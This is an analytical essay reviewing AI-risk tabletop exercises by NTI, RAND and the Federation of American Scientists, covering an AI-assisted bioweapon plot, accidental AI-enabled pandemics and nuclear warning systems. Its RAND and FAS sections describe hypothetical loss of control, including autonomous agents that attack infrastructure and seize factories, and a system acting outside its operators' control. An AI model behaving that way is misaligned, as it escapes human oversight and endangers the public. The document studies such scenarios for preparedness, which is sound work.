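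The commission of inquiry considered six kinds of measure against misuse of design tools.

| Measure | Participants' judgement | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access to powerful tools | Moderately to highly effective, and feasible | Fair access for researchers from all regions |
| Incentives, such as conditions on research grants | Supported, mainly at national level | Governments have less leverage abroad |
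| Screening built into the tools | Medium to high effectiveness, medium feasibility | The technology is immature |
| Codes of conduct | Easy to introduce | Might not deter a determined attacker |
| Punishment | Sharply divided | States might not agree on enforcement |
| Controls on training data | Least support, low feasibility | Much of the data is already public |

KILL-9 could have been hard to stop with managed access, the measure that the participants liked best. Under managed access, a developer might check a user's institution, scientific credentials and project documents before letting them use a high-risk tool. KILL-9 had a company and real scientists and could have written a respectable project plan, so it might well have passed a quick check of documents. A developer would have had a better chance of catching it by visiting the laboratory or asking other suppliers about the company.

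Most of the other measures would also do little against this group. The risk of losing a research grant will not deter people who want to end the existing order, and the threat of prison will deter them little if they expect society to collapse. Incentives and codes would work better on honest laboratories, where they could reduce accidents and make it harder for a group like KILL-9 to find careless partners.

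The participants may have dismissed data controls too quickly. They objected that the data needed to train models is already available in countless public databases. But Severance and colleagues defined the option to cover only data that was not yet public or that researchers would produce in future, and the participants hardly discussed either kind. Their objection is a good reason not to try to withdraw data that is already public, but it doesn't show that a laboratory should publish every new, sensitive dataset.

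### Four recommendations

The report makes four recommendations and notes that participants do not necessarily share them. First, governments, companies and charities should fund research on safeguards for AI in biology. Second, governments should set up institutes for AI safety and security that include biology in their work, building on commitments that ten countries and the EU made in Seoul in 2024. Third, international partners should agree on good practice through a global platform. Fourth, the report calls for more use of AI in surveillance, vaccine development and intelligence work. Three participants joined *Report Launch*, NTI's online panel about the results.

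The proposals are sensible, but they are mostly about building institutions and knowledge, which takes years. None would require governments to make synthesis screening compulsory, even though the participants had identified the purchase of physical material as one of the best points to intervene. In the third, Severance and colleagues suggest more support for the AIxBio Global Forum, in which NTI has an obvious interest as its founder.

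The intelligence proposal would have been the most relevant to KILL-9, whose purchases left a record. But a genuine start-up buys much the same things. Flagging every new biotechnology company would overwhelm investigators and burden honest scientists, so a detection system would need further signs, such as a company with laboratory purchases but no customers, investors or publications.

### How plausible was the plot?

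The organisers wrote a story in which the attack succeeds, showed it to the participants in realistic news videos, and then reported that the participants found it plausible. This is weak evidence that such an attack is likely, because the participants were asked about a group that already had scientists, money, a convincing disguise and a motive for mass murder. They could reasonably agree that AI tools would help that group without knowing how often such groups appear.

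Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda both tried to develop biological weapons. According to Severance and colleagues, such groups failed mainly because they lacked scientific expertise or because the authorities caught them first. AI might help a group gain expertise, but it would not obviously help it stay hidden for longer. In the exercise, the organisers removed both obstacles.

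Several participants described the attack as the kind of event that worries security professionals despite its assumed low probability. Some of NTI's publicity is less careful. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, O'Prey and Teran's online summary of the report, calls harmful use of these capabilities "a plausible near-term risk" and does not mention the low probability.

An improbable event can still be worth preventing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group like KILL-9 has a 10 per cent chance of forming within ten years, a 20 per cent chance of then avoiding detection, and a 10 per cent chance of then succeeding. The chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.2 per cent. With 60 million deaths if the group succeeds, the expected loss is 120,000 lives, which would justify a good deal of spending. If each of the three chances were half as large, the expected loss would be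 15,000, so the result depends heavily on probabilities that the exercise did not estimate.

In their foreword, co-chairs Ernest Moniz of NTI and Wolfgang Ischinger of the Munich Security Conference complain that public debate is divided between AI enthusiasts and pessimists. They wanted senior people to confront the consequences of misuse and discuss practical solutions, and a story in which the group failed in its laboratory would have given them little to discuss. The trained scientists also fit the participants' view that only technically sophisticated people could make such a virus at present, so beginners would have been less believable. The fictional country presumably keeps the discussion away from accusations against a real one.

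These are good reasons if the aim is to find gaps in prevention, but they do not make the exercise a test of plausibility. To test plausibility, the organisers could have asked each participant privately, before showing the videos, to estimate the chance of success at each stage. They could also have run the same plot with and without AI tools and asked what changed.

### Earlier exercises without AI

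The earlier exercises in the series nearly provide that comparison. NTI and the Munich Security Conference held one each year from 2019 to 2022, and the 2025 exercise was the fifth. Fact-checkers have described the disease in the first exercise both as pneumonic plague and as a flu-like virus.

NTI's 2020 scenario involves an engineered influenza virus that, at the end, is found to have escaped by accident from a state's secret weapons laboratory. *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats* (Yassif, O'Prey and Isaac, 2021) describes the 2021 scenario, a terrorist attack with a modified monkeypox virus. In the 2022 scenario, one state attacks another's cattle with a virus that then spreads to people, and uses cyber operations to hide its role.

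| Exercise | Fictional cause | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Accident at a state weapons laboratory | More than 2 billion | More than 50 million |
| 2021 | Terrorists with help from laboratory scientists | 3.2 billion | 271 million |
| 2022 | State attack on livestock | 2.2 billion | 120 million |
| 2025 | Extremists with AI design tools | 857 million | 60 million |

The terrorists in the 2021 scenario relied on sympathetic scientists and published research, and they caused more than four times as many deaths as those in the 2025 scenario, so AI is not what makes the 2025 scenario catastrophic. The comparison doesn't measure AI's real effect, because the organisers chose both endings, but it does show that the 60 million deaths in the 2025 scenario can't be used to measure what AI adds.

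The exercises' recommendations have changed more than their plots. In 2021 and 2022, NTI called for a new UN mechanism to investigate outbreaks of unknown origin. The 2021 participants also thought governments should decide in advance which signs would trigger action, then act without waiting for certainty. In the 2021 scenario, a fictional country that quickly brought in distancing, masks and testing had far fewer deaths than one that kept its economy open. The model was designed so that early action would reduce deaths, so the result illustrates the argument more than it supports it.

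In 2026 NTI held a roundtable on the Biological Weapons Convention in Munich, and its account of the conference mentions no tabletop exercise.

### When monkeypox arrived on schedule

The 2021 exercise became famous because of a coincidence in timing. In its scenario, terrorists release a virus on 15 May 2022. According to Science Feedback's *Monkeypox outbreak triggers conspiracy theories on social media*, British health authorities told the WHO about two real cases of monkeypox on 13 May 2022, and more soon appeared in countries where the disease was rare.

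Social media users took the exercise as proof that somebody had planned the outbreak. A musician with more than 1.5 million Facebook followers linked it to an old conspiracy theory about reducing the world's population. Another commentator said the purpose was to frighten people into buying vaccines. Tech Policy Press' *The Next Pandemic* describes a subtler form of the claim, in which people with verified Twitter accounts pointed out the coincidence and left readers to draw their own conclusions. On 23 May the American broadcaster Glenn Beck featured the exercise in a show that got more than 120,000 views on YouTube. Muller-Heyndyk (2022) reported in *False* that people also shared a New York Post article that called the similarity "eerily" close.

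The real outbreak resembled the fictional one only in the name of the disease and the date. Full Fact's *Monkeypox simulation event doesn’t mean outbreak was planned* (2022) gives the WHO's count in August 2022 as 27,814 confirmed cases and 11 deaths, against the story's eventual 3 billion cases and 271 million deaths. The real virus belonged to a known West African strain and showed no sign of engineering. Whether the dates match also depends on which part of the story one chooses. *Monkeypox Hoax* (Ssan and Bowden, 2022) puts the fictional outbreak on 5 June, when the first move takes place.

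The coincidence is also less surprising because monkeypox had been spreading in Nigeria since 2017, and there were cases in Britain and the United States in 2021. NTI said it chose the virus from several options offered by expert advisers, partly because it differed from the virus that causes COVID-19. Organisers who hold an exercise every year, choose diseases that experts already worry about and set the story a year or so ahead will eventually match a real outbreak, and nobody shared the exercises that did not match one.

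Many of the same people had made a similar claim about Event 201, a coronavirus exercise that Johns Hopkins University and its partners held in October 2019, shortly before COVID-19 appeared. NTI knew that its exercises could attract such claims. On the page for its own February 2020 exercise, it states that it developed the scenario in 2019 and did not intend it to address the pandemic.

NTI published a statement and answers to common questions on 24 May 2022, and put a notice on the web page for the 2021 report by Yassif and her co-authors. By then the claim had been spreading for days. NTI could have published an explanation with the original report, including how the organisers chose the disease and the dates. Printing "fictional" across every chart and video frame would also help, because people shared screenshots of the report, and a screenshot leaves out a notice posted elsewhere on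 a website. These steps won't persuade someone who regards any rehearsal as a plot, but they would help readers who see an image without its context.

Keeping exercises secret would probably create more suspicion, since a leaked document looks worse than a published one. The simplest precaution is to leave out calendar dates. In 2025 NTI used an invented virus, which makes an exact match with a real outbreak less likely, but it again set the outbreak on a specific day about a year and a half ahead. It could have numbered the days from the start of the outbreak, as it already did in its epidemic model.

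## RAND's repeated crisis exercises

The Munich exercise on an AI-assisted pandemic took place once, with 14 people, so nobody can tell which findings came from the problem and which from the particular participants. The RAND Corporation, whose staff were already acting out crises in the 1950s, has tried to address this by running the same AI crisis several times with different groups. By October 2025 RAND had held 52 runs, each using one of nine scenarios, according to a post by Girven, who helped conduct them. Players had spent more than 1,400 hours in total, which works out at 13 or 14 people per two-hour run. RAND now reports "hundreds" of simulations on its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page.

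Girven writes that the exercises aim for preparedness rather than prediction. RAND's researchers think artificial general intelligence (AGI) could have effects so large and hard to foresee that the American government will probably make policy mainly during crises rather than in advance. They want to find out beforehand what the government would wish it had prepared.

### A cabinet meeting in two hours

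RAND calls the format "Day After AGI". The name is slightly misleading, since the scenarios cover several levels of AI and some need only very capable systems rather than AGI. The "Day After" method is much older. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers had used it to study nuclear proliferation before they applied it to attacks on information systems in 1995. They ran that exercise, about a conflict between Iran and the United States, six times between January and June and revised it as they went.

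*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version of the exercise. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the meeting. Each player represents the interests of a department but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has run it, and nobody needs to prepare.

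Each exercise has two turns, RAND's word for moves. In the first, an expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers questions. The players discuss what the government should try to achieve, consider courses of action that their fictional staffs have drafted, and make a recommendation to the president. In the second turn, the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected direction, and they go through the same steps again. The facilitator then asks them to reassess their earlier advice. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months ahead in a world otherwise like the present, so players can't assume that somebody has fixed today's weaknesses.

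Notetakers record the judgements central to the discussion, the capabilities that players said or implied they wanted, and the playbooks (plans written in advance for a particular kind of crisis) that players thought were missing. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from all the runs of a scenario and write an after-action report, so the published findings are partly the analysts' interpretation.

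*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of an exercise in which China announces a 200-billion-dollar programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company then claims to have built it already. Players heard the same briefing but disagreed about how to respond. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or slow down Chinese work. Those who worried most about the safety of the technology were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

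### Who attacked Los Angeles?

The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack that causes self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems to fail across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players have to decide how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

A week later in the story, investigators establish that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate. The players have to say what they would now do differently. (AI agents did break into outside organisations' systems in 2026, though on a far smaller scale.)

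Four groups played the scenario over two months from spring 2025. Their advice in the first turn depended almost entirely on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
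| AI agents outside anyone's control | Lock down networks quickly across borders | Necessary partner |

A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so the players wanted a way to trace an AI-enabled attack quickly and establish whether it was intentional or accidental. They also looked for steps worth taking whoever was responsible, which they called no-regret options: stronger defences for infrastructure and military communications, isolation of data centres that might be infected, and plans to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The label is a little generous, since cutting off a data centre could harm people who rely on it.

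Smith and colleagues often state how many of the four groups raised a point, which makes it possible to see what recurred.

| Number of groups | What they raised |
|---|---|
| All four | Who carried out the attack; whether more attacks were coming; whether the government could shut down selected machines; how to strike back at the agents; backups for critical infrastructure; cooperation with other countries, including China |
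| Two | How the public would react and what to tell it; security and civil-rights objections to built-in shutdown switches |
| One | Communications that the agents had not compromised |

Every group wanted to be able to shut down machines selectively, and recognised that this would require help from the companies that make and operate them, some of which are foreign. But they were unsure how such a shutdown would work, especially if the agents already controlled the machines. Some players suggested building physical switches into the equipment. This might create a new weakness, because a switch that lets a government stop thousands of vehicles would also be attractive to an attacker.

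The players had even less idea how to fight the agents. Their proposals ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics and would also destroy equipment the players were trying to save. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far, and concluded that most of the useful work had to be done before the crisis.

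Players disagreed most clearly about whether to ask ordinary citizens to destroy machines near them. In the two groups that discussed the public, some players thought the danger might justify this as a form of civil defence. Others replied that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover, and might make the damage worse. Neither group settled the question, and they agreed only that the government would need a message ready.

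### When China repairs its own networks

In Cyber Surprise, a use of AI that would normally count as defensive starts the crisis. American intelligence learns that China has a new AI system, LING MAO, which can analyse, write and repair software. As it comes into use, weaknesses in Chinese networks disappear at unprecedented speed, and American agencies lose the access they have long used for spying. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's 2026 report, describes what followed.

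Over the next week of the scenario, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Others cripple systems in Taiwan as an approaching typhoon threatens its semiconductor factories. The evidence points to China but is inconclusive. The Chinese state may have ordered the attacks, LING MAO may be acting outside its operators' control, or someone else may be exploiting the confusion. The players have to advise the president on the lost access and the attacks.

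Six groups of RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior security officials played the scenario in 2025. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, many players were strikingly willing to escalate, and several described the choice as "use it or lose it". Players proposed sabotaging LING MAO or using the remaining access before it vanished, and some suggested trying to obtain the model itself.

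A calculation with invented numbers shows why they felt hurried. Suppose American agencies have access to 100 Chinese systems and LING MAO cuts off half of the remaining access every day. After a week, fewer than one system is left (100 × ½⁷ ≈ 0.8). Investigators may need that week to establish who attacked, so a government that waits for good evidence loses most of its means of acting on it. Acting sooner on a wrong guess would be worse, because if LING MAO turned out to be out of control, the United States would have attacked the country whose help it most needed.

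The players' proposals also conflict with one another. Sabotage could destroy the model that an intelligence operation was meant to obtain, and using the secret access at all might expose it. The groups seem to have agreed more readily on what they lacked. They had no reliable intelligence about what LING MAO could do or how far comparable American models had progressed. They also wanted playbooks for protecting infrastructure, managing economic disruption and coordinating with allies.

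Players in Robot Insurgency faced a similar question about who was responsible, and every group saw a need to work with China once it learned that AI agents were to blame. Players in Cyber Surprise never learned who was responsible, and they had heard about a Chinese system before the attacks began, so China was the obvious suspect. The two scenarios differ in too many ways to show which of these two differences mattered more. RAND has since treated Cyber Surprise as a case of lost control as well as rivalry. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* combines it with four other scenarios in a study of 26 games.

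### A pandemic that starts by accident

Viral Uplift is the scenario closest to the one in Munich, except that the outbreak is accidental. A virus that AI helped to generate escapes and causes a global pandemic. Several states and other groups then race to acquire biological weapons made with similar help from AI. The players have to advise on the pandemic and the race at the same time.

Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report on ten runs with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject experts. The players' advice depended on four issues:

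- whether AI is a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer"
- whether the government gains more by restricting AI models or by concentrating on particular hostile actors
- what would deter a state from using such a weapon, and at what point the United States should escalate
- how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

Participants ranked better disease surveillance and early warning as the most needed capabilities. They also wanted ways to monitor the spread of AI-enabled weapons, and more intelligence and counterintelligence. ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), a short third-party summary, adds that participants thought containing advanced AI was probably infeasible and preferred to build resilience, for example through more vaccines and treatments.

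The high rank of surveillance is understandable, because it helps whatever the cause of an outbreak and players who disagree about everything else can support it. It can't prevent the release, however. The scenario may also have favoured surveillance, since players who have just spent two hours in a simulated pandemic will naturally want earlier detection.

### Restrict the models or pursue the actors?

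The dispute over whether to restrict models or pursue actors matters because the two approaches use different parts of government. Restricting models means setting rules for developers, such as requiring them to check users, make models refuse dangerous requests and limit what they release. Pursuing actors means using intelligence work, sanctions, deterrence and police operations against those who might build a weapon. Shenk and colleagues identify this choice as one of the questions that the players' advice depended on. Other RAND work, outside research and the scenario itself provide reasons for each approach.

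One reason to restrict models is that the government can do it without knowing who the attacker is. A handful of companies develop the most capable systems, while anyone in the world might misuse them. A watch list contains only people already under suspicion, so a group that has never tried anything won't be on it.

The accident in Viral Uplift is an even better reason, because a policy aimed at hostile actors might well have overlooked people who released the virus unintentionally. A developer might have prevented the release by checking the laboratory's safety arrangements before giving it access to a powerful model.

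Restriction also becomes more attractive if AI can replace skills that people once had to learn in a laboratory. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on the need for this hands-on knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complicated chemistry to build an explosive, and they think language models can put much of what such a project needs into words. The case shows that a determined person can go further than experts might expect. But his work was in chemistry, not virology, and he did it years before such models existed, so restricting them would not have stopped him.

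Those who would focus on actors can reply that restricting a model works only while somebody controls it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND exercises that tested a version of this problem with a cyber scenario. Criminals exploit FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer has public backing. In the first turn, a government can put pressure on the developer. In the second, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appears, and the government loses that leverage. American rules also do not bind states that build their own models.

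The number of dangerous actors may also be small, as argued in an article summarised in an annotated bibliography by CGSR (2026), a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The article refers to American unease about Russian and North Korean weapons programmes and doubts about whether Iran and China comply with the rules. It accepts that AI lowers some barriers but argues that the largest obstacles are still testing a weapon in the real world and delivering it. If so, governments should direct intelligence and defences at a few capable and motivated states. This argument is strongest for established programmes, applies less to the non-state groups in Viral Uplift, and does not cover the accident.

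Restricting models usually means losing some of their benefits, and that loss is especially serious in this scenario because the pandemic has already begun and scientists may urgently need the same models to develop a vaccine. Pursuing hostile actors mostly avoids this loss, though investigators may still mistake honest laboratories for hostile ones.

Much of this depends on the first issue in RAND's list, which is whether AI is a force multiplier or a game changer. A force multiplier mainly helps people who are already capable, and they are few enough to watch, whereas a game changer also gives more people access.

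In an invented example, ten capable actors each have a 2 per cent chance per year of attempting an attack and succeeding, which gives 0.2 expected attacks per year. Close surveillance of the ten halves their chance. If AI is a game changer, it also adds 1,000 newcomers, each with a 0.05 per cent chance per year, for another 0.5 expected attacks per year. Restrictions keep the necessary models from four-fifths of the newcomers but don't affect the ten, who have other means.

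| Expected attacks per year | No measure | Watch the ten | Restrict models | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps only the ten | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| AI also adds newcomers | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Each side is right about the case in its own row of the table. The advantage of restricting models also depends on how well access to them can be controlled. If open-weight versions are so common that restrictions keep out only one newcomer in five, the 0.3 rises to 0.6, and restricting models does no better than watching ten people.

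The two approaches also support each other. Counterintelligence helps enforce restrictions on a model, because the model is no longer restricted once a foreign state steals it. Even an imperfect restriction can provide some time. The British government's 2026 estimate that open-weight models take about three months to match closed ones suggests that this time might be short, but a few months would matter to a government that used them to prepare treatments and surveillance. According to ThinkTankWeekly, the exercises pointed to a need for both approaches.

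Timing probably explains part of the dispute. Restricting a model is most useful before others can copy it, but action against particular groups is still possible afterwards. Viral Uplift begins after the virus has escaped, when rivals are already trying to catch up. Participants who started a year earlier in the scenario might give restriction more weight, and one way to test this would be to work backwards from the crisis.

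### What repetition adds

A single group can get stuck on one idea because a former general is persuasive or because nobody present understands power grids. When a different group with the same briefing gets stuck on the same idea, one person's influence is less likely to be the cause.

A unanimous result is stronger evidence when an exercise has been run with more groups. Suppose only half of all similar groups would raise some issue. The chance that all four groups in Robot Insurgency would raise it is (½)⁴, or about 6 per cent, so a unanimous result there could still be luck. For the ten groups in Viral Uplift, the chance is (½)¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. These figures generously assume that the groups are independent and typical.

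Repeating an exercise also makes rare ideas more likely to come up. One of the most useful points, the need for uncompromised communications, came up in only one Robot Insurgency run, so a reader who looked only for the most frequent points would miss it. Almost everything else the players wanted depended on such communications. They could not have coordinated a shutdown with companies, or called Beijing, over networks that the agents controlled. If one group in four would think of this, the chance that it comes up at least once is 25 per cent in a single run, 68 per cent in four runs (1 − 0.75⁴) and 94 per cent in ten.

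The need for independent technical expertise appeared in several exercises with different stories. In Two Moonshots, players wanted to check technical claims about AGI. In Robot Insurgency, they wanted to analyse AI agents quickly, and in Europe, officials had to rely on a developer's own account of its model's risks. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, which covers 26 games about economic disruption, recommends that governments become able to evaluate advanced AI themselves. These crises have little else in common, so the need probably does not come from one scenario's plot.

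The recurring demand for attribution is less impressive, because the organisers made the attacker hard to identify in each exercise. It appears in Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise and RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, where players struggled to decide in time who was behind a campaign of disinformation and sabotage. More runs average out the players' habits, but not the influence of a script that every group receives. The notetakers also look for missing capabilities each time, so they will always find some.

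### Who plays, and for how long

For Robot Insurgency, RAND looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI policy or whose agencies might feel its effects. It then invited others who had shown an interest or were recommended by its experts or earlier invitees. People who already thought AI mattered were therefore more likely to take part, so the players' concern about rogue agents is weak evidence of how worried American officials are in general.

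The groups were also less senior than the setting suggests. Of the 50 places across the four runs, current or former government principals filled seven and current or former government staff filled ten. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33, and 15 of these went to junior analysts. One group consisted entirely of government people, while another had nine junior analysts among its 12 members. Comparing these two groups might show whether experience changes the advice, but Smith and colleagues don't say which group raised which point.

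Most players in these three scenarios were probably American. All of them advised an American president, and nobody played China and responded to their moves. A Chinese group might see LING MAO's repairs as ordinary maintenance and American sabotage as the start of the conflict. RAND has begun to broaden its range of players. Its *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games held in Europe or with European scenarios, and the economic games included people from Asia.

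In the three European cyber exercises, fifteen to twenty senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members whose own state had funded the developer at fault. Acting against the company meant admitting a government failure and damaging a national asset. This conflict of interest was quite different from the rivalry with China, although Shamir and colleagues found a familiar desire for independent expertise. The officials also spent time debating whether they faced a crisis at all, and afterwards asked for thresholds agreed in advance.

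Two hours is also very little time for 13 players, who have about seven minutes each to speak if briefings take half an hour. Real principals would be rushed too, but they would have staff to investigate their questions and could meet again the next day. In a short meeting, players can easily ask for a capability but have little time to discuss what it would cost or who would run it. The players didn't have to choose between backup power systems and faster analysis of AI models, as a government with a limited budget would.

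RAND also writes both turns beforehand, so a group that shuts down half the country's robots faces much the same second turn as a group that does nothing. The exercises therefore can't show which response works.

RAND's researchers made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion, as their predecessors had done in 1995. This improves the scenario but makes the runs harder to compare, since two groups may disagree only because they saw different versions of the text.

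The changes planned for future runs could be more informative. Smith and colleagues suggest giving players a way to identify the attacker quickly, or better-protected infrastructure, to see how much it helps. RAND could measure the effect on players' decisions by giving the new capability to a randomly chosen half of the groups and keeping everything else the same. If players who knew who the attacker was still gave conflicting advice, faster attribution would help less than all four groups believed.

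## Expert workshops on AI with nuclear, cyber and military technology

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) draws on workshops in which specialists discussed how AI might change nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks. It has a wider scope than RAND's exercise, in which players advised a president during a single crisis, and it doesn't follow a storyline. Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded the Federation, an American think tank, in 1945.

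Between 2025 and 2026, the Federation held six roundtables and also briefed policymakers, with more than 300 participants. The Future of Life Institute was a partner and paid for the work, though the Federation notes that the Institute may not share the authors' views.

The Federation wanted a shared way to think about these risks rather than a consensus, so its conclusions are not the result of a vote. The participants who agreed to be named include Joel Predd, who directs RAND's centre on AGI, and Jaime Yassif of NTI, who co-wrote the account of the 2021 monkeypox exercise. The conclusions are therefore not fully independent of earlier exercises, and where the projects agree, it may be partly because they consulted some of the same people.

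### Three views of AI's future

The Federation groups opinions about AI into three views, which differ on how capable AI will become and who or what acts.

| View | Who acts | Usual comparison | Dangers that seem urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage | People who sell, buy and use overrated tools | Cryptocurrencies, earlier AI booms | Fraud, wasted investment, systems that don't work, officials distracted from present harms |
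| Normal technology | People and institutions that use AI | Steam, electricity | Unreliable systems in critical roles, too much trust in them, harmful capabilities in more hands |
| Autonomous power | Increasingly, AI systems themselves | Biological evolution, pandemics | Loss of human control, extreme concentration of power |

Suppose a defence ministry plans to buy an AI system to help interpret data from missile-warning satellites. Someone who holds the mirage view would worry that the supplier has exaggerated what the system can do. Someone who holds the normal technology view would worry that the system is right so often that officers stop checking it. Someone who holds the autonomous power view would worry more about a far more capable successor, which might use its access to military networks to pursue aims that nobody gave it. Depending on which view it held, the ministry could respond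 with an honest trial before purchase, independent checks, or strict limits on what the system can access.

People with different views also rely on different evidence. Some extend the trend in test scores, while others look at how systems fail in real workplaces. Some who fear loss of control argue that direct evidence would come too late. The Federation of American Scientists therefore suggests asking what evidence would count for or against any proposal, and whether it would arrive in time. It also lists better testing, more openness about what models can do, and government staff who understand them as measures that people with different views could support, which makes them good candidates for a robust policy.

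The Federation concentrates on the normal technology and autonomous power views because it thinks they show global dangers most clearly. This probably gives the mirage view too little weight. In a nuclear crisis, an unreliable warning system that a ministry bought because of a supplier's promises could be as dangerous as a very capable one.

### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

The Federation organises its analysis around a formula that American security agencies often use:

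Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the people or groups who might cause harm, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence is the resulting harm. The formula closely resembles *N* × *p* × *H*, the rough formula for expected harm used earlier, but draws more attention to the defender's weaknesses.

The Federation argues that AI may raise all three factors at once. In this invented example, it raises each by half.

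| Factor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Threat (attempted attacks per year) | 10 | 15 |
| Vulnerability (share that succeed) | 2% | 3% |
| Consequence (deaths per successful attack) | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Risk (expected deaths per year) | 200 | 675 |

Risk rises by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, although no single factor has doubled. A government can reverse this by cutting each factor by a third, which brings deaths back to 200. If it can act only on vulnerability, it has to cut the share of successful attacks from 3 per cent to about 0.9 per cent to get the same result.

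Multiplying averages can mislead when the factors depend on one another. Suppose half of all years are calm, with 5 attempts, a 1 per cent success rate and 500 deaths per success. The other half are tense, with 15 attempts, a 3 per cent success rate and 1,500 deaths per success. The averages are again 10, 2 per cent and 1,000, which multiply to 200 deaths a year. But the calm years have 25 expected deaths and the tense years 675, so the true average is 350. Multiplying the averages ignores the fact that all three factors are higher in the same years, which is quite likely if international tension both encourages attackers and overstretches defenders.

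A defender who reduces one factor can also change another. Attackers may move to an easier target after a government strengthens the first one, so lower vulnerability in one place can mean more threat in another. For polio, one of the Federation's examples, vaccination reduces both factors by making people less vulnerable and leaving less virus in circulation.

Analysts who lack real quantities and multiply scores instead face a different problem. Suppose one danger scores 1, 5 and 5 on scales from 1 to 5, and another scores 3, 3 and 2. The products are 25 and 18, so the first looks worse. If the same scales ran from 0 to 4, the scores would be 0, 4 and 4 against 2, 2 and 1, and the products would be 0 and 4, so the second would look worse even though the dangers are the same.

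The Federation accepts that the formula is only a rule of thumb. It also points out that threat and vulnerability can merge. If poor oversight lets an AI system act against its operators' wishes, the vulnerability has created the threat, and an analyst who scores the two separately may count the same problem twice.

### The worst cases

The Federation describes worst cases in several fields as stress tests, without claiming they are likely. In biology, people with harmful aims develop a dangerous agent faster than health authorities can detect and respond to it. In the cyber case, coordinated attacks on power, finance or hospitals spread to other systems, and nobody knows who is responsible. AI-generated falsehoods could gradually destroy trust in information and might accompany one of the other attacks. The Federation also considers a loss of control over AI, which could happen suddenly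 or as people hand over decisions a few at a time.

In most of these cases, AI makes familiar kinds of harm easier, faster or more closely linked. In its entry on nuclear and radiological dangers, the Federation thinks AI is unlikely to let terrorists build advanced nuclear weapons in the near term. It worries more about attacks on nuclear facilities or the spread of radioactive material. AI could help with planning, but attackers would still need the material.

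### From a faster warning to a nuclear crisis

The more serious danger involves states that already have nuclear weapons. The Federation discusses several ways AI could destabilise a crisis, and one could lead to the next.

The sequence starts with earlier warning of a possible attack, which AI can provide by combining data from many sensors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need 12 to confirm the launch, leaving leaders 18 minutes to decide. Software that confirms the launch in four minutes would give them 26.

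*Leaders may still end up with less time to decide.* The Federation expects fast analysis to put pressure on leaders to respond fast. A leader who waits may look weak or fear losing the advantage of moving first, so the minutes saved go unused. Fewer people take part in the decision, and they check less of the information. Because the loss of time comes from how governments and rivals behave, a government could partly prevent it by reserving the saved minutes for checks.

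*They rely more on automated advice.* People under pressure tend to accept what a system tells them, especially if it's usually right. This is dangerous when the event it detects is very rare. Suppose a warning system examines 1,000 harmless but ambiguous events a year and classifies 99.9 per cent of them correctly. It will raise about one false alarm a year. If the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for every real attack. An officer who knows only that the system is 99.9 per cent accurate might conclude that an alarm is almost certainly real. Others may ignore the system because it has been wrong before, so the response could depend on who is on duty.

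Two governments can escalate a crisis by misreading each other. A government that mistakes a software fault for an attack may put its forces on higher alert. Its rival's systems detect the change, and the rival raises its own alert level, which seems to confirm the original warning. A conventional strike can start the same process if it hits a command centre that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, because the other side may conclude that its nuclear weapons are the real target. Leaders can't take back a strike, and they may find it politically difficult to withdraw a public accusation.

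The Federation's main historical example is from 1983, when a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American attack and the officer Stanislav Petrov disregarded the alarm. The incident shows that false warnings happen and that a person's doubt can matter, but also that the danger existed long before modern AI. Nobody can know whether Petrov's superiors would have launched if he had believed the alarm. The Federation offers no case in which AI has pushed two states towards nuclear war, and it says that safeguards remain robust in many settings and that instability is not inevitable.

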